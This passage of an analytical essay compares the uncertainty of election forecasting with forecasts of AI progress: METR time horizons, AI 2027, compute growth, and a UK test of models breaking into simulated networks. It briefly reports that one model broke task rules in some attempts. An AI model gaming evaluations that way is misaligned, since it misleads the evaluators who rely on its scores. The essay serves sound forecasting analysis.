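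A forecaster writing in early September does not know whether a crash is coming, so the stated uncertainty has to allow for one. Campbell writes that history is full of events that could have derailed a forecast. He could leave 2008 out when estimating the coefficients and still count its miss in the error. The average error he reported to the Center for Politics was 1.6 points without 2008, and it is about 2.3 with it. He treated two of the eight elections from 1992 to 2020 as abnormal, 2008 and 2020.

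### From votes to electoral votes

A national model needs one more step to name a president. In postmortems published alongside Campbell's *Closeness Counts in Horse Shoes, Dancing, and Forecasting*, Lewis-Beck and Tien convert votes into electoral votes with an equation fitted to the 16 elections from 1948 to 2008:

share of electoral votes = −200.15 + 4.91 × share of the popular vote

In the equation, one more point of the popular vote brings almost 5 points of the electoral vote, or about 26 electors. The equation's standard error is 7 points, or 37 electors, even when the popular vote is known exactly. It worked well in 2012, when it turned a forecast of 52.7% for Obama into 315 electoral votes and he won 332. In 2016 it would have given Hillary Clinton 273 electoral votes, a bare majority, based on her 51.1%, but she won 227.

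### Intervals of seven and ten points

Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, put these uncertainties into one Bayesian model, which keeps a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and carries them through to the forecast. They applied it to state results from 1952 to 2012, allowing for errors in the coefficients, the choice of predictors and the step to the Electoral College. For predictors of typical strength, they concluded that a 95% interval should reach about 7 points either side of the forecast nationally and about 10 points in a single state.

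An interval of 7 points corresponds to a standard error of about 3.6 points. With that error, a candidate would need a forecast of 54.6% of the vote to have a 90% chance of winning it. Linzer notes that two of the 2012 models gave Obama a 10% or 11% chance. The lowest vote forecast for Obama in the *PS* collection was 46.9%, which corresponds to a chance of about 19% with a standard error of 3.6 points.

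Carrying the same error through Lewis-Beck and Tien's equation gives a standard error of about 100 electoral votes, close to the 92 Abramowitz found for his 2020 electoral-vote equation.

The misses since 2012 suggest that a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points is about right. Douglas Hibbs's final forecast for Obama in 2012 was 46.6%, more than 5 points too low, a miss he put at about two of his model's standard errors. In 2016 and 2020 modelers published some 22 national forecasts, counting Fair's in 2016. Two missed by more than 7 points, when about one would be expected with that interval. But forecasts for the same election share errors, so these are far from 22 separate tests.

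In every presidential election from 1988 to 2024, the president's party won between 43% and 57% of the two-party vote, so an interval that wide centered on an even split would have covered all ten results. A forecast moves the center of the interval but does little to narrow it.

Linzer's 2012 forecast, which combined fundamentals with state polls, gave Obama about a 99% chance of winning at one point in the campaign. In Votamatic's *Is 99% Too High?* he defended the figure but said it depended on "whether you believe the historical model". After the election he reported on Votamatic that many of his state forecasts had been overconfident.

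His remedy for the shortage of elections was more data about voters, above all from polls. In 2012 pollsters published more than 1,200 state polls covering over a million people. Such data can improve a forecast of the current election, but they don't give a modeler more past elections from which to learn how conditions affect votes. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, found that a model fitted to one election predicted later ones poorly, even with perfect knowledge of how the population would change.

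### How long a fair test would take

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to show that a forecaster has skill. They asked when a skilled forecaster would have a 95% chance of having called more elections correctly than a pundit who picks winners by flipping a coin.

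| How often the forecaster picks the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had picked three of the last four winners, so it belongs in the 75% row if that record reflects its true skill. After one election, a forecaster with that skill is ahead of the pundit 37.5% of the time, behind 12.5% of the time and tied 50% of the time.

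The calculation assumes that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit's guesses are unrelated to the forecasts, and that each election is independent of the last. These assumptions all make the test quicker than it would be in practice. Requiring a 95% chance that the forecaster is ahead makes the test slower, as does counting only whether the forecaster named the right winner.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s forecast, objected to that last choice in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). Models forecast the size of a win as well as the winner. He wrote that treating 1984 or 1996 as a coin flip would have been ridiculous, and that forecasters already know they can do better.

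The number of elections it takes for a model to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who always guesses 50% depends on how lopsided elections are. This is a rough calculation based on squared errors on the vote share. It holds if the model's forecasts vary around 50% from one election to the next and its misses are independent of its forecasts.

| Type of period | Spread of forecasts around 50% | Typical miss | Picks the winner | Elections needed, counting winners | Elections needed, comparing vote shares |
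|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some landslides | 4.5 points | 3 points | 81% | about 15 | 7 |
| All close | 1 point | 2 points | 65% | about 65 | 46 |

Gelman is therefore right about a period like 1948 to 1996, when 12 or 13 elections were plenty to show that a good model predicts better than a coin flip. If elections stay as close as they have been since 2000, showing this would take closer to the centuries that Grimmer and colleagues estimated. Gelman granted that their conclusion depended heavily on elections staying that close.

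Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would take until 2028 to distinguish the coin-flipper from a forecaster who started in 1980 and was right 85% of the time, and longer if the comparison were with a pundit who could recognize an obvious landslide. G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, also wanted a tougher comparison, with someone who expects each state to vote as it did last time. But he thought that grading forecasts on vote share would distinguish them from guesswork much sooner. The economist Rajiv Sethi suspected that a coin-flipper would lose a lot of money in prediction markets.

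### Telling good forecasts apart

The two sides agree that there are too few elections to choose between reasonable forecasts. Grimmer and colleagues imagine a favorite whose true chance is 89% in every election, a forecaster who always says 89%, and a rival who always says 85%. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score only if favorites have won more than 87% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. The share of wins can easily fall below 87% by luck, and it takes 647 elections, or 2,588 years, before the chance of this drops under 5%. If the rival always says 50%, seven elections are enough.

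Gelman reached a similar conclusion in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (*Nature*, 2024), where he wrote that it could take hundreds of years of elections to rank forecasts that stay within reasonable bounds. Past results can still rule out extreme forecasts, such as those that gave Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016.

### Why 50 states are not 50 tests

Each presidential election also produces 50 state results, which looks like a way around the shortage. The trouble is that a forecaster who is wrong in one state is often wrong in others for the same reason, as the polls were in 2016. Grimmer and colleagues put this into a formula for how imprecisely a record measures a forecaster's true accuracy:

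variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

N is the number of states, T is the number of elections, σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same election. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which doesn't contain N. Rearranging the formula shows that one election is equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent tests.

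| Correlation between results | Independent tests from 50 states | Independent tests from 3,000 counties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Going down to counties hardly helps, and in practice neighboring counties share more errors than states do. (AI models released around the same time may be no more independent as points on a trend.)

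Many states are also too easy to predict to count as tests of a model. Enns and Lagodny report in *Using Election Forecasts to Understand the Potential Influence of Campaigns* that their model correctly predicts 94% of state results from 2004 to 2016. Predicting that every state would vote as it had four years earlier would have given the right result about 90% of the time. The difference is about eight state results over four elections.

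Getting more states right does not guarantee a better national forecast either, as Sam Wang's results in 2016 showed.

To test how much state results help, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew up to 1,000 elections from it, preserving its links between states. They then measured how long that model would take to outperform four rivals reliably. On the Brier score across states, it took between 14 and 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years. On error in electoral votes, it took 39 elections against FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast, 653 against a forecast called The Cycle, and more than 1,000 against *The Economist*'s. The simulation repeats the same election, so it leaves out changes in voters and polling that would lengthen the wait. The longest waits are the least worrying, because two forecasts that take 4,000 years to tell apart must be very similar.

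### Fundamentals, polls and an even split

Grimmer and colleagues also compared fundamentals forecasts with poll-based ones for the elections from 2008 to 2020. The average of the fundamentals forecasts missed the two-party vote by 1.0 point, and the final poll-based forecasts missed it by 0.9. The fundamentals forecasts had the advantage of averaging, which cancels some of the individual errors of ten or more models, while the poll-based forecasts were not combined with others. The poll-based forecasts had the advantage of timing, because they could use information up to the day before the election.

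The averages for earlier years were much worse. In 2000, the mean of nine fundamentals forecasts was 5 points too high for Al Gore, the vice president. Over the eight elections from 1992 to 2020, the yearly averages missed by 2.1 points, while guessing 50% every time would have missed by 2.3. With so few elections, that 0.2-point difference could easily be luck.

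## How AI progress is extrapolated, and the record so far

Election modelers have about 20 results to work with, while AI forecasters have a few dozen models released since 2019. Many of the best-known AI forecasts start from a single chart of those models, published in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take.

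### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the longer tasks, and its own staff did the shortest. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated.

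Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are estimated by the fit. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which gives the model an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

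A horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI agents, which carry out tasks step by step using tools, are usually several times faster than people. Across tasks at its horizon, an AI succeeds about half the time, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

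Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for 13 models and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, so reaching 59 minutes took about 11 doublings in six years. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days.

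Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over 24 months, the horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months (3.4 doublings) and 64-fold if it doubles every four months (six doublings).

### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks rather than new models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

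*METR Benchmarking* reports that, in METR's later data, the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

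The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set under timed conditions, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, broke the rules of the task in some attempts. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

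In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the points move up together and the slope of the line stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

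### Forecasts that start from computing power

Before METR's chart, the most discussed forecast of AI came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when someone could afford to train an AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. It first estimated the compute, or amount of calculation, that such training would need. The low estimate was the calculation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and the high one was all the calculation animal brains did during evolution. Estimates in between were based on the size of the brain and the length of the tasks the AI would have to learn. Cotra then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

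Fair and Abramowitz could fit the link between growth and votes to past elections, but Cotra had no past cases of transformative AI, so her link between compute and ability came from theory and judgment. Her low and high estimates were about 17 orders of magnitude apart. Kwa and colleagues credit her work, and similar work by Joe Carlsmith, with connecting training compute to the length of tasks an AI can do. METR's contribution was to measure that length.

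The best-known forecast to use the METR trend is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. One of the models behind the scenario extended the METR trend to the horizon at which an AI would match the best human programmers, with a constant doubling time in some runs and a shrinking one in others.

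Its successor, the AI Futures Model, uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecaster chooses the level of effective compute at which AI becomes an "automated coder", meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. The model then projects when the company will reach that level and how much AI speeds up later research. At first, forecasters used the time horizon to set the required level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this method serviceable but admit it has "huge weaknesses", including that no one knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder.

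They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the speedup that AI gives human engineers. They extend uplift minus one, so that no speedup counts as zero. Suppose that engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and that the excess doubles every six months. After two years the excess has grown from 0.5 to 8, and engineers work nine times as fast. Uplift is closer than a test score to what a company cares about, but it is harder to measure, and somebody still has to decide how much of it amounts to automation.

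All of these forecasts, including simple extensions of the METR line, assume that whatever drove past progress, above all the growth in compute, will continue.

### Different curves through the same points

In June 2025 the forum writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One target was the accelerating version of the trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

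D + 0.9D + 0.81D + ... = 10D

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal objected that the starting horizon therefore barely affects the forecast. He also objected that several different curves fit METR's few points and then diverge.

Every curve in the table starts from a one-hour horizon in February 2025, roughly that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column gives METR's later measurements.

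| Months later | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | Starts at 4 months, each doubling 10% shorter | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 21 | 8 hours | 38 hours | about 130 hours | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra and others) |
| 24 | 11 hours | 64 hours | about 420 hours | |
| 36 | 35 hours | 512 hours | about 3.8 million hours | |

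After a year the two faster curves differ by two hours. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone ran from about 5 to 66 hours, so no measurement at that point could have distinguished them. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 7,000. The two invented election equations, one based on incomes and one on jobs, had the same problem, except that here the curves are certain to disagree once they are extended.

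Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that could do anything a person can do would complete tasks of any length, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must become infinite on some date, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. Cotra, who now works at METR, supports this argument in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a software project that takes months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. An AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of almost any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because splitting a project cleanly is itself a long task.

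The argument is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when acceleration starts or how fast it goes, and the forecast date depends on both. METR fitted linear, exponential and accelerating curves to the data up to March 2025, and the plain exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Because the data show no slowdown, tiny changes in the early points would greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a reason not to fit such a curve, but not evidence that progress has no ceiling. So far the four-month line in the table has done best, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way and "a work week" is a round number.

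The same difficulty came back in November 2026 with much more at stake. METR had spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

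A forum user, dprkay (2026), then found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the scores also fit a one-time jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That is still a large speedup, but a forecaster who treats the jump as part of the ongoing trend will predict much higher scores than one who treats it as a single event. Outsiders have little evidence for deciding which reading is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

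### How many observations there are

The original trend rests on 13 models, and the January 2026 version on 11 that led the field when they came out. These 11 are not independent tests of the trend, because developers copy one another's methods. One method, reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The models also take the same test, and Kwa and colleagues found that when one model does better on a task than the task's length would suggest, others tend to as well, with an average correlation of 0.40.

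If the models' distances from the true trend had a correlation of 0.4, then under Grimmer and colleagues' formula for state results, eleven models would be worth 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.4), or 2.2 independent ones. The 0.4 is only an illustration, because Kwa and colleagues measured the correlation across tasks, not across time.

Kwa and colleagues calculated METR's interval for the doubling time by resampling the tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore shows how much the slope depends on the choice of tasks. It does not account for the small number of models, or for the possibility that the next few years will be unlike the last few. James Campbell's average error, calculated without 2008, had the same limitation.

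*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the method produces a straight line almost automatically. METR assumes a particular shape for each model's curve and mostly adds models that it expects to push the record higher, and developers work hard on these kinds of task. This is partly right, because choosing models that set records guarantees that the line goes up. But it doesn't guarantee a steady rate, and the rate has changed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimates that the doubling time was about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

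AI forecasters have one advantage over election modelers. New models come out every few months, so forecasters can check a year-end forecast when the year ends. But their data lack variety because nearly all come from one long boom.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Before 2025, forecasters mostly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and the others were mostly specialists. In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due. Four concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and when AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters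 expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but it did so in July 2025.

The institute has since set up a larger standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly answers questions about AI. Many of the questions concern 2030 or later, so the panel has a short record.

AI progress has also been faster than METR's original trend line. Kwa and colleagues extended that line and calculated that AI would reach a time horizon of one work month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach one work month in mid-2027.

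In January 2026, when the longest time horizon of any model was about five hours, Cotra published a forecast for the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she forecast 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in March she wrote that 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100. By November the longest horizon was about 40 hours, which matched her 80th percentile in January and was less than half of her March guess. The year is not quite over and METR's tasks have changed, but she seems to have underreacted to the trend in January and overreacted to one model in March.

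*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and predicted too much progress for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. By July 2026, newer data had also raised their estimate to about 75%. They were grading their own scenario, but others had already noticed the shortfall. In August 2025, commenters on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the end of 2025, had a 50% horizon of only about five hours, and 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long.

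Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also considered an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 a serious possibility, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but the jump he had thought possible did not happen.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their dates several times. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 because METR's revised trend was steeper and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In November the whole group concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if no one deliberately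 slowed down. It was reasonable to revise the forecast as the evidence changed, and they had promised to do so, but a forecast that has moved by a year or more in each direction within 18 months is uncertain by at least that much.

Forecasters have more often underestimated progress in AI's measured abilities than overestimated it, and the clearest change in METR's trend was an acceleration in 2024. The record alone doesn't support expecting AI progress to slow down just because the 2016 election showed that trends can break.

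### Test scores and real work

Most people want to know how AI will affect jobs, science or security, but a time horizon measures something narrower. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and have answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others. The average task had 3.2, and none had more than eight. They judged that writing a good research paper would have at least nine. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But success on messy and tidy tasks rose at similar speeds during 2023 and 2024, which suggested that AI performance on real work would lag behind its test results but follow the same trend.

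Randomized trials directly test how AI affects work. In METR's 2025 trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced programmers choose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The models they mostly used had horizons of around an hour, but these programmers already knew their code and had to do much of the checking and correcting themselves.

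METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. By then many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, or held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The study therefore probably missed the work where AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design. A forecaster who relied only on the 2025 result would have been badly wrong a year later, though no controlled study has measured by how much.

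Companies' own records show a similar gap. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its target, set the previous autumn, of building an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled person a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They did well at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. The two reports may be consistent, because the intern works "under human direction" and the 46% is for work without help. Whether a forecast succeeds can therefore depend heavily on how its milestone is worded.

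The 46% looks low next to a horizon of a 40-hour work week, partly because METR counts the time a task would take an outsider. On tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, 40 hours for an outsider is about 2 to 8 hours for someone who already does the job, which is roughly what OpenAI found.

Some of the gap remains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model in September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, against about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October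 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the benchmark trend and the real one would have different slopes, which is a much bigger problem for forecasters than a constant gap.

The 80% figure is a harsh measure for real work, though. If more than one request in five were impossible, or so badly described that nobody could satisfy it, no model could succeed 80% of the time at any length, and its 80% horizon would be zero however able it was. Four months of data from one company is also too little to establish a slower trend. I would be surprised if the gap closed quickly, but the 12-minute figure does not establish the limit of what these models can do.

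Work that passes a test may also fall short of what the job requires. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the code changes that had passed a standard automated benchmark, usually over quality or the project's conventions. METR's November update tried to measure judgment itself. AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year before had been clearly below it.

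In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan base an argument about the pace of change on this contrast. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones, and they expect changes in people and organizations to determine how fast its effects arrive. If they are right, predicting those effects would take a forecast of how institutions respond as well as a perfect forecast of the time horizon, just as a perfect forecast of the national vote needs a forecast of the states. Their argument is weakest where AI can act without waiting for an institution to adopt it, as in hacking.

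### Steady progress and a sudden result

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to take over one, which was small and weakly defended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, never succeeded against the institute's hardest network, which had strong protections and no planted way in. On December 1 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both taken over the hardest network, without help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

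General benchmarks showed little sign of such a change. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

A long chain of steps can turn a small improvement into a sudden success. Suppose an attack works only if 30 steps in a row succeed, each with the same chance of success.

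| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

When the success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, the attacker seems to make little progress, but from 95% to 99% it goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. These numbers are only an illustration, because real attackers can retry a failed step or find another route. Silver's estimate of Trump's chances was too low because he multiplied probabilities in the same way, and here too it matters whether the steps are independent. They may not be, since a model that finds one flaw in a network is probably good at finding the next.

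The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than intended. The extra access could explain some of the jump if GPT-5.6 Sol did not have it too. Even so, an all-or-nothing result can change completely while the index moves by 4 points, much as a small shift in the national vote can decide the Electoral College. To forecast the date of the break-in, someone would have needed to know how reliable a model had to be at each step, which the trend line does not show.

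## If growth in computing power slows or changes its meaning

Forecasts of AI progress depend on compute much as election models depend on the economy. Forecasters can measure compute, have theoretical reasons to expect it to matter, and have seen it rise alongside AI ability for as long as anyone has tracked it. A forecast based on compute can therefore fail in the same two ways as an election equation. The input may be out of range, because compute grows at a rate not seen in any past year, or the relationship may change, so that each unit of compute produces more or less progress than it used to.

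### What has made compute grow

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. At the fivefold rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports similar growth, of four to five times a year, in earlier counts of a wider set of models going back to 2010.

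Developers have achieved this by using more chips at once, buying better chips for the same money, and training for longer. The table splits the growth using Epoch AI's rates. The figure for more chips is the total divided by the other two.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total (in doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on more chips at once | 2.4× | 54% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 25% |
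| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

The cost of a training run, which depends on the number of chips and how long they run, has grown about 3.5-fold a year. More than half of the growth in compute comes from companies spending more on chips, and only a quarter from better chips.

The fivefold figure describes 2020 to 2025 better than 2026. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used on a model, and Epoch AI has few estimates for closed models released after early 2025. Spending is easier to follow. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

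### What could slow it down

Training runs will probably stop getting longer soon. A long run ties the developer to today's chips and methods while better ones appear, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worth it. On the current trend, the leading runs will reach that length around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless developers added chips faster.

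**Electricity.** AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much power as New York State uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of measurement. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

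The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, or 3.3× a year. Multiplying by the 1.4× from longer runs gives 4.6×, close to the growth in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow only as fast as the largest site, unless developers spread each run over several sites.

Local opposition has had a small effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth canceled over three years. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the biggest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 alone at nearly $700 billion.

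The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The leading companies can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it, and they still have room to do so. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20% share quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% in five. After that, they could grow little faster than the total.

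New chip plants take four to five years to build, but output from existing plants can still jump. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

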